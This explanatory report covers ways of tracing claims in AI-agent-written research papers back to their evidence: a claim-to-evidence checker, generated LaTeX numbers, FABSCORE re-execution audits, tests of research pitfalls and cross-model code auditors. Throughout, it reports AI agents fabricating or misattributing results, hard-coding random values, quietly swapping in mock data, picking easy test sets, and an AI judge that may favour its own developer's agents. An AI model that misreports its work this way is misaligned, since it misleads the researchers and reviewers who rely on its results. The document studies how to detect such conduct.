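Prompts are the main privacy problem. A researcher may have pasted in a patient's details, an unpublished manuscript or a password. vaibify can remove parts of a transcript, but Barnes advises researchers to read it themselves before publishing. vaibify can also publish a hash of a private instruction file in place of the file, which protects long documents but not short ones. If a file contained only a date of birth, anyone could hash the roughly 40,000 dates of the past 110 years and see which one matched.

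When researchers withhold a file, readers should be able to see that it is missing. The software in *AIPOCH Open-Science* keeps the record of a withheld file and marks its contents as unavailable. It blocks some omissions, such as that of a file whose contents also appear in evidence that must stay in the package.

The remaining effort depends mostly on when a group starts recording. A wrapper that writes a record after each run takes an afternoon to set up and then needs little attention. Reconstructing the same history after a year of work may be impossible. Barnes lost most of the early prompts for vaibify, so vaibify's own development lacks the full transcript that Level 4 requires.

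### Connecting claims to their evidence

Even a complete history of `results.csv` doesn't show which claims in the paper rely on it. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a separate record for each claim. They argue that logs of an agent's model calls are too far removed from what a reviewer wants to know. A single run can leave hundreds of log entries for a reviewer to search through to check one number.

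Suppose the paper claims that the new controller leads by 7 points, although the results give 84% and 79%. Under this proposal, the log would contain the following records:

1. The results file, with its hash.
2. The draft of the paper, also with its hash.
3. The step that extracted the claim from the draft.
4. The claim itself, with a link to the two success rates that should support it.
5. The check that compared the claim with those rates.
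6. The verdict "unsupported", with the claimed 7 points and the 5 points found.

A reviewer could then search for all unsupported claims and find this one directly. If the group corrects the sentence, the old claim and its verdict stay in the log, and a new record links them to the correction.

The proposal separates a claim's origin from the evidence for it. The sentence about 7 points has a complete history, since it came from a draft that an agent wrote after reading the results, but the results don't support it. A log with only one kind of link between files would not show this difference. Yin and colleagues also show how to translate their records into PROV, with claims and files as entities and the steps between them as activities. They do not treat a claim's record as a guarantee of truth, since the check may be wrong or the evidence may be invented.

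*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system of the same name, built around a similar rule. The system searches the literature, runs experiments and writes a paper, and every claim must lead back to a source through a recorded chain. A citation must lead to a real publication with matching content, a number to a recorded output, and a description of the method to the code that implements it. A conclusion must follow from other claims that already have support. For example, a lead of 5 points follows from results of 84% and 79%.

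ScientistOne first applies the rule to an outline, where each factual claim has a tag that points to its evidence, such as a line in a log. A program checks the tags, a language model checks for exaggeration and contradictions, and the system rewrites or drops claims that fail. It then writes the paper and checks the claims again, because rewording can change their meaning.

Meng and colleagues audited 15 papers from ScientistOne and 15 from each of four other systems. Re-running the code confirmed the reported score in all 12 ScientistOne papers that this test covered, compared with 42% for the weakest system. Because the test covered only 12 ScientistOne papers, the 95% confidence interval for the system's underlying rate runs from about 74% to 100%. None of ScientistOne's 337 references was invented, while other systems invented up to 21% of theirs. The same team designed ScientistOne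 and the audit. ScientistOne also differs from the other systems in many ways besides its tags, so the comparison can't show how much the tags contributed.

The last step removes the tags from the paper, so readers can trace a number to its source only if the separate records are also public.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes another system, which limits what a paper may conclude. Weak or incomplete evidence can trigger a repair or restrict the conclusion to the tested system as a whole. Without a sound ablation test, the group in the controller study could report that the new controller beat the baseline, but could not credit the part that estimates the load.

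These systems compare the text with the evidence as part of the writing process. Most projects don't enforce this comparison. Even the agents in *Into the Unknown*, which knew that their numbers had to trace to the logs and had access to those logs while writing, often reported numbers that contradicted them.

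## Tracing reported numbers to the runs that produced them

Suppose the controller group's paper gives the baseline's success rate as 71.0%, but this number comes from a short trial run. Whether a check notices the mistake depends on which question it answers:

| Question | How to check | Answer for 71.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Could the stated procedure produce this number? | A granularity test such as GRIM | Yes, with 1,420 successes in 2,000 episodes |
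| Does the number appear in the files? | A search of the result files | Yes, in the trial run's file |
| Does the number belong to the result described? | Tracing it to its run | No, the fully trained baseline reached 79.0% |

Only tracing exposes the error, but tracing by hand is slow because an agent's folder can contain thousands of recorded values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that does part of the tracing, and tested it on papers from *Into the Unknown*, whose public release includes the files the agents wrote. The program follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files and can show which recorded value the verdict is based on.

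### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

The checker starts with the text file that LaTeX, a typesetting system, turns into the paper's PDF. It extracts every number with at least two significant digits that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It saves each number with the surrounding 160 characters, or with the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.

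The checker skips whole numbers because most are counts, years or labels, so it would miss some false claims about how experiments were run. The benchmark's official judge found papers that reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine, or 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

Next, the checker lists the numbers in machine-written result files, such as logs and tables, with their file paths and labels. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because finding a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it. It also skips bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, since a reported average is rarely copied directly from raw data. In the controller study, this rule would exclude all 4,000 rows of `results.csv`, so the group would need to save the success rates in a separate summary file.

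The checker then looks for matching values. A reported value v with d decimal places matches a recorded value u if u rounds to v:

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

For percentages, it also tries 100u, so 84.0% matches a recorded 0.8402.

Several recorded values may match, so the checker scores each one by how many words its label shares with the paper's text:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of content words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the recorded value's label and file path. The numerator is the number of words that appear in both sets, and |C ∪ E| is the number that appear in at least one. Suppose the text around 84.0% has 15 content words, including "new", "controller", "baseline", "mean" and "success". The file `main_run.json` contains 0.8402 under the label `new_controller.mean_success`. The label and path have six words, four of which are also in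 the text, so the two sets together contain 17 different words. The score is 4/(√17 × √15), or 0.25. S is the highest score among the matching values.

A high score can still be a coincidence if the files contain many similar values with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are wrong values close to the reported one. They differ from it by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in both directions. The checker then computes

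p = (1 + number of decoys that score S or higher) / 11

The verdict depends on S and p:

- **Certified:** S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. If no decoy scores as high as the reported value, p is 1/11, or 0.09. A single decoy that does so raises p to 0.18, and the number fails.
- **Untraced:** no recorded value outside the bulk data matches.
- **Unattributed:** a recorded value matches, but S is too low or p is too high.

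Alfaqeeh and colleagues illustrate the rule with two numbers from the benchmark papers. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. Two recorded values matched, and the better match was 0.87487, labeled `half_chain_entropy_bits`, with a score of 0.38. No decoy between 0.8739 and 0.8759 scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its methods. A simple search would have accepted this number because it matched 24 recorded values. But the best match was a training setting with a score of 0.11, which was 0.01 below the threshold, so the checker left the number unattributed. Human annotators reached the same conclusions about both numbers.

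The formula scores shared words but doesn't detect contradictions. Suppose the agent swaps the two success rates and reports 79.0% for the new controller. The matching label is now `baseline.mean_success`. Because the sentence compares the two controllers, "baseline" is also in the text, and the score is 3/(√17 × √15), or 0.19. The checker would certify the swapped number unless a decoy scored as high. It could also certify the trial run's 71.0%, because the formula doesn't lower the score for a file called `trial_run.json`.

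The checker has to guess the link between text and data because the papers don't record it. Yin and colleagues propose claim records that would store this link, but the design is still untested.

### Misattributed or invented

Two annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, leaving 211 reported results. The annotators traced 158 of these to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and six did not appear at all. After correcting for how they drew the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers had a wrong source.

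Some of these mistakes are easy to recognise. One paper reported the baseline's fidelity, 0.9992, as that of its proposed method. Others reported one seed's result as an average over three seeds, or a standard deviation as an error rate. Another paper reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only match was a logged step time of 1.57 seconds.

That last match may well be a coincidence, which is a problem for the whole estimate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched the files for decoy values, and about 88% of them matched something. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, we would expect about 47 to appear in the files by chance, which is the same number that did appear.

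This doesn't show that the numbers were invented. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the matches were unrelated lines, and a baseline's value placed in the proposed method's row looks like a specific mistake. The official judge found hard-coded results in only two of the 135 papers. Still, finding a number in the files is weak evidence that the agent took it from there. A log showing which file the agent read just before writing the sentence would be stronger evidence.

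Some of the six missing numbers seem to come from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them, so the six are not necessarily invented either.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Both annotators belonged to the research team, though they could not see the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, but only after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 labels stayed the same and five changed to "wrong source". The original labels may therefore have been too generous, which would make the checker look more accurate than it is.

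### How well the checker works

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85 to the right source, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval: 84% to 97%). A simple search for the value is almost useless by comparison, since it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the text around each number and the checker's three best matches. The table compares the methods on 129 results that the team had not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

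| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Share of the 94 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker and language model agree | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

The checker and the language model have the same precision here, but the model accepts many more numbers, so it also lets more errors through. Over all 211 results, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. The best approach is to accept the numbers that both accept and have a person check the rest, starting with those that both reject.

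According to the human labels, between 57% and 72% of the numbers that the checker does not certify are traceable. The checker certifies about 23% of results across all the papers, which at that rate leaves 77 uncertified in a paper with 100 results. Anyone who treated all 77 as false would be wrong about roughly 44 to 55 of them.

Many of the misses occur because a sentence reports several numbers, which dilutes the overlap in words, or because a result has a vague label such as `value_2`, which gives the checker nothing to match. A group can avoid both problems by saving each result under a descriptive name and putting fewer numbers in each sentence.

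The decoy test reduces the share of traceable numbers the checker finds from 60% to 49%, without improving its precision on the labelled sample. But on a separate set of deliberately wrong values, it reduces the share the checker certifies from 19% to 1.3%. The decoys are therefore worth keeping if an agent might invent numbers, but they are less useful for catching real numbers in the wrong place.

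When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the 135 benchmark papers, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 got 14%, although the official judge had rated its integrity highly. The judge applied only two or three conditions about traceable numbers to each paper, so it may have checked the headline results and missed problems elsewhere.

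Differences in how traceable the agents' numbers are can't fully explain the gap between agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to traceability because the checker found about half of the labelled traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents combined. But if 92% of certified numbers are correct, the checker must have found at least 70% of Astra's traceable numbers, about twice its overall rate of roughly a third. Astra's files were probably easier to match as well. Astra's figure is less certain because the comparison included only four of its papers.

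Certification also doesn't mean the experiment was sound. If the coin-flipping script saves its 84.0% under `new_controller.mean_success`, the checker will certify that figure. *AutoResearch* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for its own ledger of evidence.

### How much the verdict depends on the judge

Language models that judge whole papers can disagree even when they use the same rules. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 benchmark papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. The two models disagreed on eight papers, seven of which Claude passed.

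Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because each judge gave the same answer on at least 93% of the conditions when it regraded a paper. The average difference was small, with Claude marking 5.4 percentage points fewer of the integrity conditions as failed, or about one condition per paper. But a paper fails if it misses any condition, so a difference of one can change the verdict.

Compared with Astra, Claude was most lenient towards agents that ran on models from Anthropic, its own developer. The share of conditions it marked as failed was 8.6 points lower than Astra's for those agents, 2.2 points lower for agents on OpenAI's models and 3.8 points lower for those on open-weight models. This could be favouritism, but a difference this large between Anthropic's agents and the rest would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The two judges also ran in different software with different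 access to files. No human expert settled their disagreements, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

An integrity pass rate therefore means little unless the judge and its set-up are reported. A group that uses a language model to compare drafts should keep the same model and set-up throughout, or a change of model could look like an improvement in the papers.

### Generating numbers instead of retyping them

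The simplest way to prevent copying mistakes is not to copy. A script can read the result file, calculate each number and write it to a small file that LaTeX inserts into the paper. For the new controller's success rate, the script could look like this:

```python
record = json.loads(Path("records/run-027.json").read_text())
raw = Path("results.csv").read_bytes()
digest = "sha256:" + hashlib.sha256(raw).hexdigest()
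require(record["outputs"]["results.csv"] == digest,
        "results.csv is not the file that run-027 wrote")

results = pd.read_csv(io.BytesIO(raw))
rates = results.groupby(["controller", "seed"])["success"].mean()
value = f"{100 * rates['new'].mean():.1f}"
Path("numbers.tex").write_text(
    "% Generated from run-027. Do not edit.\n"
    f"\\newcommand{{\\NewSuccess}}{{{value}}}\n")
```

The last line defines a LaTeX command, `\NewSuccess`, that stands for 84.0. The paper loads `numbers.tex` and uses the command in place of the number:

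```latex
The new controller succeeded in \NewSuccess\% of episodes.
```

The PDF then shows "The new controller succeeded in 84.0% of episodes." If the group repeats the experiment and gets 83.6%, it points the script to the new run, and the number changes everywhere in the paper. The same script can generate whole tables. It should also generate counts such as the number of seeds, which the claim-to-evidence checker does not check.

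Researchers were using code to fill in the numbers in their papers before AI agents wrote papers. *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020) describes Maneage, a framework that lets readers change a setting and regenerate the PDF with updated numbers. *The State of Reproducibility Stamps for Visualization Research Papers* (2024) includes numbers generated by an analysis script.

*The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025) explains that copying by hand can mix numbers from different versions of an analysis in one paper. The collaboration, a group of theoretical physicists, therefore requires a separate generated file for each table and recommends generated commands for all numbers in the text that have an uncertainty. Each file should begin with a short provenance record and a warning not to edit it by hand.

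A rule like this needs to be enforced, because an agent can still type a number directly into a sentence. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that enforces it for the results section. The language model has to link every number to its source, and a program sends the text back if a link is missing or wrong. If the model derives a new value, it must supply the formula, and the software does the arithmetic. Readers can click through from a number to its table, the output file and the lines of code that produced it.

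Other systems compare the finished text with a list of measured values. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the mean, standard deviation and individual seed results for each experimental condition in a list that the writing agent can read but not change. The system fills the tables from this list, then checks every number in the draft against the values for the relevant condition. It rejects the draft if a number in the abstract or results has no match.

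A looser version of this check would miss many misattributed numbers. The system in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts a table cell if it is within 1% of a measured value and blanks it otherwise. For a measured 84.0%, the system would accept anything from 83.2% to 84.8%. As described, it compares each cell with the whole list of measured values, so the baseline's success rate would also be accepted in the new controller's row.

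### What generated numbers still miss

Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting numbers from result files would remove most of the misattribution they found, but they did not test this. Agents in the benchmark often inserted computed values through LaTeX commands. A work record in *Into the Unknown* shows an agent comparing such numbers with the logs of a repeated run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues don't separate inserted numbers from typed ones, so we can't tell from their results whether misattribution was rarer among the inserted ones.

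A script can also read the wrong run. If someone replaces `run-027` in the code above with the number of the trial run and supplies that run's file, the hash will match because the trial run really did write it. The group should therefore keep the approved run number in a file that the agent can't edit. The script can also check the run's record against the plan:

```python
require(record["seeds"] == list(range(10)), "wrong seeds")
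require(record["checks"] == {"planned": 64, "run": 64, "failed": 0},
        "the run did not pass all 64 checks")
```

A trial run with only a few minutes of training would fail this test, because it can't pass the tripwire for minimum training time.

The script may read the right run but report the wrong quantity. Writing `rates['baseline']` instead of `rates['new']` would put the baseline's rate in every sentence about the new controller, and writing `std()` instead of `mean()` would report a standard deviation as a success rate. Because the script generates both the text and the tables, the same mistake will appear in both, and comparing them won't reveal it. The group can catch it by running the script on the file of invented episodes, which has known success rates of 84% and 79%, and reading the resulting sentences.

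It also helps to have someone else plant the errors when testing these checks. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested software that re-checks the archived records of agent runs. It caught all 26 corrupted records that the testers had designed from its written rules, but only 25 of 39 from an outside source.

Automatically updating the numbers in a paper doesn't update the claims written about them. Suppose the paper says that the new controller "clearly outperforms" the baseline, and a repeated experiment reduces the lead from 5 points to 0.3. The PDF will show the new rates next to the old claim. A script can halt if the lead falls below a chosen minimum, but someone first has to notice that the claim depends on the lead.

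Even correct numbers from a correct script can support a wrong conclusion. Before adding links from numbers to code, Ifargan and colleagues let data-to-paper choose its own research questions for ten papers. The tables matched the analysis output in all ten, but two papers contained serious errors. One misinterpreted a correct analysis, and the other used a wrong analysis. Links would have made both papers easier to inspect but would not have prevented either error.

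Agents can also choose which correct numbers to emphasise. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on five papers by AI agents whose numbers were all reproduced when a reviewer re-ran the code. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates. Another reported that adding embeddings (numerical representations of data) improved the results, although shuffled embeddings had changed them just as much. Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for qualifying its claim in this situation, but it did not apply the rule in the abstract. After the review, it revised its main result to say it had not established that the embeddings caused an improvement.

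## Audits that read and re-run the code

In a re-execution audit, a person or another agent reads the code and reruns it to see whether it produces the reported results. This usually takes longer than the other checks, but it tests whether the code ran the experiment the paper describes. The claim-to-evidence checker would pass the coin-flipping script's 84.0%, for example, but anyone who opened the script would find the fault within a minute.

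### From claims to verdicts

FABSCORE, the audit that found the invented success rates in submission 220, gives the job to a coding agent in four steps:

1. The agent lists the numerical results in the paper's tables and results section, along with every figure. Each one is a claim.
2. It reads the paper, code and logs without running anything, and settles the claims it can.
3. For each remaining claim, it runs the smallest useful part of the code. If a result file is missing, it must first try to regenerate it.
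4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Example in the controller study |
|---|---|
| Verified | A new run gives 84.0% again |
| Data fabrication | The program generates start conditions from a formula |
| Experiment fabrication | The script draws each success at random |
| Result fabrication | The paper gives the trial run's 71.0% for the baseline |
| No code files | The folder has no code or output for the claim |
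| Insufficient evidence | The folder has `results.csv` but not the program that wrote it |

If a claim has several faults, the agent reports the earliest one, in the order data, experiment, result. To label a claim as fabrication, the agent needs code or output that contradicts the paper, so missing code alone is never enough. Verifying a figure requires the data behind it, not just the finished image.

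The agent doesn't list settings as claims, so it never separately checks a statement such as "we used ten seeds". If the code trained each controller only once, the agent could catch this only while checking the success rates.

### Results for 144 papers

Chen and colleagues applied FABSCORE to 6,978 claims from 144 AI-generated papers. It verified 50.0%, flagged 21.2% as fabricated and left 28.8% undecided. These rates vary widely between sources.

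| Source | Year | Claims | Verified | Undecided | Flagged | Papers with a flagged claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 2024 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% of 30 |
| MLR-Agent | 2025 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% of 30 |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% of 27 |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% of 27 |
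| FARS | 2026 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% of 30 |

AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS are automated research systems, while the Agents4Science papers had human co-authors. The agent could not decide two thirds of the claims in the accepted conference papers, which is mostly why those papers look much better than the rejected ones. Among the claims it did decide, it flagged 37% in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones.

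Most of these papers come from old models. AI Scientist used GPT-4o and other 2024 models, and MLR-Agent used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did best because it has more advanced models and a more elaborate team of agents, but they don't name its models. Two thirds of the papers in *Into the Unknown* did not agree with their code, so FARS's 0.4% doesn't mean that recent systems have solved the problem.

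Experiment fabrication accounted for 1,174 of the 1,479 flagged claims. In 45% of these, typed-in or simulated values replaced part of the experiment. Wrong formulas caused another 24%, and steps that differed from the paper's description caused 19%. Data fabrication accounted for only 99 claims, about two thirds of which were based on mock data. Submission 307, for instance, reported an improvement on real data, but the scores were a list typed into a script, and a comment in that script mentioned creating synthetic data "for demonstration".

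Of the 206 result fabrications, 86% contradicted the stored logs. One FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where its own results file had 2.2. Only about 21 claims were classified as conflicting with a new run. A language model did the classification, so the shares are approximate, but they suggest that a group with little computing time could find most such faults by reading the code and logs.

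FABSCORE counts any mismatch between paper and code as "fabrication", including a wrong statistical formula or an output folder that mixes two runs. The word is misleading for some of these mismatches, since formula errors and coding bugs make up about 22% of the flagged claims and many are probably honest mistakes. The 21.2% is therefore closer to a rate of silent failure than of invention.

### How reliable the verdicts are

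Chen and colleagues tried two auditing agents, and six AI researchers checked the claims the agents flagged in 30 of the papers, two researchers per claim. They confirmed 142 of the 144 claims flagged by Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (98.6%) and 270 of the 337 flagged by Codex running on GPT-5.4 (80.1%). In 54 of the 67 Codex claims they rejected, Codex had reported a fabrication where the researchers found too little evidence to decide.

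Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full audit because it raised few false alarms. But Codex found 128 more confirmed fabrications in the same papers. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 142 of at least 270 fabrications, or at most 53%. The researchers checked only claims that an agent had flagged, so we don't know how many fabrications both agents missed or how many "verified" claims were wrong. Claude Code's real share may therefore be lower than 53%.

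A separate test also suggests that agents miss many discrepancies. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* cites SciCoQA, a benchmark with 92 real discrepancies between papers and code, on which the highest detection rate was 46.7%. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound.

The 98.6% is less certain than 144 cases would suggest. One typed-in list can invalidate every cell of a table, so the cases aren't independent. The researchers also saw the agent's verdict and explanation next to each claim, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

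### Papers alone are not enough

Agents4Science also had AI reviewers, which ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 according to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025). These reviewers raised concerns about only 14% of the claims that FABSCORE flagged in the conference's papers. The problems they noticed were usually contradictions within the paper, and only 4% of the relevant reviews mentioned a mismatch with the code.

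Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, directly tested how much an auditor gains from seeing the code and logs. They first looked for four pitfalls in two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to develop methods for deciding whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. Because this task was invented, the systems could not have seen the answers in training.

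The first pitfall was choosing easy test data. Each system picked four of 20 data sets. The AI Scientist v2 made 18% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it was not shown earlier scores, and 47% when the instructions included those scores, which were higher for easy data sets. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list.

To check for data leakage, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test cases the wrong label. A method that learns the true rule perfectly then scores 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something is wrong. Three runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. Neither of the two systems they tested had trained on the test data, but both sometimes used a subset or generated their own data without saying so in the papers they wrote. This check requires no knowledge of how the code might go wrong, so a research group can use it on a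 copy of its own data.

The third test gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors that made results look worse on one of them. The systems didn't systematically pick the measure with better results, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first.

The last pitfall was choosing which experiment to report based on its test results. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and swapped their test scores, so that the best in training became the worst in testing. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training results before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

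Gemini 2.5 Flash then audited 200 projects for each pitfall, half of which contained it:

| Files available to the auditor | Pitfalls found | False alarms | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped most with data leakage, where correct verdicts rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. The experiment added both at once, so it's unclear which mattered more.

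A false-alarm rate of 30% is still too high for unsupervised use. If one project in ten has a given pitfall, auditing 100 projects would produce about eight correct flags and 27 false ones. A newer model would probably do better, but real cases may be harder to find than those in the test, because the prompt told the auditor which pitfall to look for and Luo and colleagues had planted some of the pitfalls by hand.

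### Writing down the requirements first

An auditor who starts from a finished paper has to work out what the experiment should have been. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, describe ABE-Ralph, a system that reproduces published machine-learning experiments and fixes the requirements before any code exists. It stores them in YAML, a simple text format for structured lists. A version for the controller study might look like this:

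```yaml
data:
  file: start_conditions.csv
  records: 2000
training:
  runs_per_controller: 10
  minimum_minutes: 15
required_parts: [load_estimator]
evaluation:
  episodes_per_run: 200
  metric: success_rate
  compare_with: baseline
```

The list also limits what the agent may change when a run fails. If the graphics card runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 to 64 pixels a side. Before the main run, a separate step looks for the real data set and blocks synthetic substitutes.

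ABE-Ralph then applies three checks. One parses the code and compares its structure with that of the original method, which should reveal a missing component. Another assesses whether the code and logs follow the logic of the experiment. The numerical check requires the new method to beat the baseline if it did so in the paper, and its score to be close to the published one:

sign(m − b) = sign(m\* − b\*) and |m − m\*| / |m\*| ≤ ε

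Here m and b are the new scores of the method and the baseline, the starred values come from the paper, and ε is the tolerance. Even a sound reproduction fails this check if it contradicts the paper. Chance can also reverse the sign. If the controller group trained each controller only once, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between training runs, a real lead of 5 points would appear as a deficit about 19% of the time.

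Yu and colleagues report that 93% of 30 reproduction runs executed, but only 13 passed all three checks. The other 17 had 33 failures between them:

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations |
| Unreported change to the set-up | 6 | After a download error, it trained a model from scratch instead of loading it |
| Core method replaced | 5 | Exact-match text lookups took the place of a text generator |
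| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | In a short run, simpler networks beat the proposed one |
| Wrong label in the results file | 2 | The scores were correct but had non-standard names |

The last of these is a formatting problem, since the numbers were right. The small-scale reversals are more troubling because they can occur even when the code is correct. A controller that needs long training to overtake the baseline would lose in a two-minute test, and reading the code would not reveal why.

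"Clean" here means only that a run passed the system's own checks. Yu and colleagues report no human review of the 13 clean runs or the 17 others, so the rates of missed faults and false alarms are unknown.

### A published audit report

Agents4Science published code audits of its submissions. Claude Code wrote the *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 295, a paper about using a language model to find new catalysts. The report opens with a summary and a risk level, in this case "critical". It then lists red flags, each with a file, line numbers, a piece of code and the consequence for the paper. After the red flags, it gives a judgement on whether the code can reproduce the results, a list of requests to the authors and the files reviewed.

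The main finding concerns density functional theory, a method for calculating the energies of materials. The paper reported such energies, but the code drew them at random:

```python
"formation_energy": -0.5 + np.random.uniform(-0.3, 0.3)
```

The audit also found a silent fallback. Without an access key for the language model, the program returned three candidates typed into the code, whereas the paper claimed more than 250. Another function set each material's estimated stability to a random value between 0 and 0.2 electronvolts per atom. According to the paper, 82% of the materials were below 0.05, but only about 25% of such random values would be, so the published figure probably didn't come from this function either.

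Some of the red flags are weaker evidence than others. The auditor treats numbers with 16 decimal places as a sign of placeholder data, but Python routinely writes computed values at that length. The auditor also concludes from a misplaced NumPy import that nobody had ever run part of the program, but the import does take effect when the file is run as a script. A short test would have shown whether that part worked, but the report lists no commands that the auditor ran.

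The list of requests is the most useful part for a research group. It includes the code that produced the results, the output files of the energy calculations, the records of calls to the language model, and the code's history. Authors who did the work could supply most of these within a day.

Risk levels need the same care as individual flags. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 213 rates the code "high" partly because of a bug in the evaluation, which could well be an honest mistake. The rating for submission 284 is also "high", but one of its two main reasons is false. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on that paper says GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini do not exist, although OpenAI had released all four before the report's date. The auditor probably relied on out-of-date training data. The *Audit Summary* for submission 53 describes a study of GPT-4.1-mini and rates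 it "low".

### A second model as reviewer

Like a second implementation, an AI auditor can have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. Using another company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

CrossAudit, a code-auditing product, requires the model that audits the code to come from a different company than the model that wrote it. Its developer measured its limits in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to steps of scientific computing problems, and tests written by scientists showed that 81 solutions were wrong and 150 were correct. GPT-5.6 Terra then read each solution eight times, without seeing the tests. A solution counted as flagged if any reading found a serious fault.

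The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt opened with the whole research problem, the auditor flagged 88% of the wrong solutions but also 69% of the correct ones, sometimes because a single step didn't solve the whole problem. When the prompt named the step as the thing to check, the rates fell to 73% and 36%. Asking "is this research sound?" is likely to raise more false alarms than asking whether a particular function draws 200 start conditions per seed.

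With the better prompt, a single reading flagged 62% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones. The other seven readings raised detection by only 11 percentage points and increased false alarms by 16 points.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also audited its own solutions, and the share of wrong ones it flagged was 47 percentage points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's. Shared blind spots could explain this gap, but Haiku also flagged fewer correct solutions, so it may be a less capable or more lenient auditor. The verdict depends on which model does the audit, as it did with the judges that graded whole papers.

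Dong's study of reported results gives a clearer reason to use an AI auditor. Fixed rules for tracing numbers caught all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the log contradicted each other, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, and a later review found that its reason was sound in 21. The coin-flipping script belongs in the group with matching records if it also logs its invented episodes.

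For faulty data sets, rules based on the documentation caught 92 of 140, the auditor caught 65, and together they caught 112. Some "false alarms" in these studies turned out to be real defects in items that Dong had prepared as clean examples. The study is one person's test of his own product, so the exact rates need independent confirmation. In practice, fixed rules should check whatever they can, and the model should check the rest. Each flag should include a line number and, where possible, a short command that demonstrates the fault, so that a person can check it in a few minutes.

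### When nobody can re-run everything

An agent tried to reproduce 133 tables and figures from 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference and succeeded with 48. For each table and figure, the papers' authors had filled in a checklist with the command to run, the expected output, the tolerance, the running time and any part that outsiders can't reproduce. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) explain that most of the failures were not the papers' authors' fault, because some papers use private data and some experiments take too long for a conference to re-run.

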